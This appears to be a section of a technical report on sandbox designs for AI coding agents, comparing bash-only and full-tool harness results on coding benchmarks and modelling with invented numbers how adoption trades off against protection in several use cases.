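The smallest model often tried to call tools it had learned in training that were unavailable. These calls ended 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench. The largest Nemotron model combined several steps in one shell command, which helped cut its average cost per SWE-bench task from $2.33 to $1.11.

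Mistral's model shows that a capable model can still need tools beyond bash. On SWE-bench, 32.8% of its bash-only runs ended without editing any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with all the tools. It did better with bash alone on Terminal-Bench, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The extra tools also checked edits for errors and blocked overwrites of files the model had not read, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools. Because a harness could provide the same checks through "execute", even Mistral's large loss on SWE-bench isn't evidence that the provider needs more operations.

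### Persistent terminals and debuggers

Experiments with persistent terminals come closer to testing the value of a live shell. Terminal-Bench's own harness, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a tmux session that stays open, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-5 scored 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Terminus 2, 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. These public submissions used different prompts and settings, but their scores give little evidence that the persistent terminal was a large advantage.

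*AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long optimization tasks, compared mini-SWE-agent with Terminus 2 on 25 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.13 higher with mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower. The researchers had rewritten mini-SWE-agent's instructions to discourage models from stopping early, which may explain much of the gain. Still, mini-SWE-agent could keep improving a program through many rounds of edits and measurements without a persistent terminal.

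Time limits don't necessarily prevent long jobs either. In *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild programs from scratch, each mini-SWE-agent command must finish within three minutes, but a model can start a longer job in the background and check its output file later. This works only if the sandbox keeps the job running between calls, and AgentCore's ordinary "execute" does not.

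Interactive debuggers may be more useful to future agents than to earlier ones. *debug-gym* (2025) gave agents Python's debugger. Even the strongest models made only some use of it, and the researchers suspected that training data contained too few examples of people debugging step by step. Models have improved a great deal in the more than a year since that result. An agent can use the debugger through tmux, so it doesn't need a live shell for this.

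Network access may matter more to agents than any of these features. Terminal-Bench tasks commonly involve installing tools, and the chemistry agent needed to download Java. An agent with a live shell but no access to a package registry could fail a task that a bash-only agent with the registry on its allowlist would finish.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people want from a coding product. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, points out that SWE-bench doesn't reward streaming output, progress displays or protection against destructive actions. SWE-bench's tasks have automatic tests, so nobody has to judge how a page looks or feels.

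### When adoption outweighs protection

A weaker sandbox can prevent more damage than a stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected loss from running untrusted code is 1 with no sandbox, 0.10 with a wide sandbox and 0.02 with a narrow one, but fewer people are willing to use the narrow one.

| | Wide sandbox | Narrow sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when someone uses it | 0.10 | 0.02 |
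| Share of people who use it | 80% | 60% |
| Contribution from users | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080 | 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 |
| Contribution from non-users | 0.20 × 1 = 0.200 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.400 |
| Total | 0.280 | 0.412 |

The wide sandbox results in lower total losses because more people use it. The narrow sandbox protects its users better, but the added losses among non-users far exceed the losses this prevents. Making the narrow sandbox even safer would hardly help, because the total loss would still be 0.40 even if it prevented every loss for its users.

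With *a* for adoption and *ℓ* for the loss when someone uses the sandbox, the total is:

*aℓ* + (1 − *a*) = 1 − *a*(1 − *ℓ*)

The narrow sandbox matches the wide one's total of 0.28 when *a* × 0.98 equals 0.72, which requires about 73% of people to use it. The narrow design can therefore lose about 7 of every 100 people and still match the wide one, but it can't if it loses 20.

If an employer makes the sandbox compulsory and everyone complies, the narrow one has the lower total, 0.02 compared with 0.10 for the wide one. But developers may still do a share *b* of their work outside the narrow sandbox. The total is then 0.02(1 − *b*) + *b*, which reaches 0.10 when *b* is about 8%. A developer who moves one session in ten to an unprotected laptop would cancel the benefit, assuming the wide sandbox would have kept all ten sessions inside.

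Offering both designs could do better than offering either alone. If 60% of people choose the narrow sandbox, 20% choose the wide one and 20% use neither, the total is 0.012 + 0.020 + 0.200 = 0.232. However, some people who could manage with the narrow sandbox would choose the wide one for convenience. The provider would also have to maintain code for live shells and port forwarding, and that code could expose the narrow sandbox's users if both sandboxes share a control plane.

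The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the wide sandbox's loss were above about 0.27 instead of 0.10, the narrow one would have the lower total even with 60% adoption. The adoption gap could also be much smaller than 20 points, since most non-users in Prasakis's survey had never considered using any sandbox. With 75% adoption, the narrow sandbox's total would be 0.265, slightly below the wide one's.

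The model assumes every job is equally dangerous, but the people who refuse a narrow sandbox may have the most complicated projects, with more credentials and private data at risk. A sandbox that ran nothing would also get a perfect score, because the model leaves out the value of work that doesn't get done.

### Batch grading of code

A university that grades 10,000 student programs, or a laboratory that scores AI-written ones, knows what each job needs before it starts. The five operations in the example specification cover the whole job. Nobody has to visit a web page, and each guest can work without network access.

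The people who write the programs don't choose the sandbox, so the compulsory case applies. The operator also has little reason to bypass the narrow interface once the grading script works. Even Werner would accept a small sandbox here, since the essay exempts jobs that run a piece of code and then discard the environment.

Diagnosing an unclear failure is somewhat less convenient for the operator. Because the inputs are fixed, they can rerun the program in a new guest with more detailed logging. This won't reproduce every failure, especially those that depend on timing, but a grader seldom needs to explain every crash.

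The operator should keep the expected answers outside the guest, because the submitted program can read and copy them if the grader stages them with the inputs. The grader should collect the program's output and compare it with the answers on a trusted machine.

### An unattended coding agent

Suppose a company has an agent update a project's dependencies overnight and return a patch. The agent may have to install packages, start a database, run tests for an hour and load the application in a browser. The guest must be close to a full computer, but the agent can do all of this through "execute" and a few named files.

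The results for bash-only agents suggest that a capable model would lose little under this arrangement. If the company uses a weaker model, or one that edits files poorly through bash, it can add file tools to its harness without needing new operations from the provider. The company must still give the agent a way to get packages, such as a read-only mirror, and let the hour-long tests keep running between calls.

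The agent does most of the diagnosis itself. If it gets stuck overnight, the developer can't step in and has only a log and perhaps a snapshot to examine the next morning. The lack of a live shell matters more to a developer who wants to watch the agent and correct it as it works than to one who is asleep and would not have used one.

A company that runs its agents on its own servers can require the narrow sandbox, but it should check how often developers take failed jobs elsewhere. The provider's log shows which requests the provider refused or cut short. If many jobs end because the agent couldn't reach a package registry, adding that registry to the allowlist would help more than SSH. If developers keep copying stuck jobs to their laptops to debug them, temporary shell access to a copy of the guest may be worth the extra attack surface.

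### A developer building a web application

A strict interface hinders work the most when a developer and an agent build a web application together. The developer changes a page, tries it in a browser, notices that a button is in the wrong place, and asks for another change. Screenshots and scripted tests can't replace this routine.

Developers on their own machines can usually choose their tools, so adoption matters more here than in the other two cases. Even at a company that requires the sandbox, running the code directly on a laptop is an obvious workaround.

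Adding an authenticated router for declared web ports could keep many of these developers in the narrow sandbox. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the router raises the narrow sandbox's loss from 0.02 to 0.04 but also raises adoption from 60% to 78%. The total becomes 1 − 0.78 × 0.96, or about 0.25, compared with 0.28 for the wide sandbox. At a loss of 0.04, the narrow sandbox breaks even with the wide one at 75% adoption, so most of the developers who left would have to return.

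The developer can apply the agent's file changes as patches, but reviewing one after every small adjustment would soon become tedious. A shared folder avoids that work but exposes the host's file server to the guest. As a compromise, the developer can let the agent make many changes inside the guest, view them through the router, and export one patch when the feature is ready.

Some developers will still need more than a narrow interface provides. A mobile application may use a protocol that the router doesn't support, and diagnosing a crash that happens once a day may require a live debugger. For those projects, a wide sandbox with strict egress rules is a better choice than an unprotected laptop.
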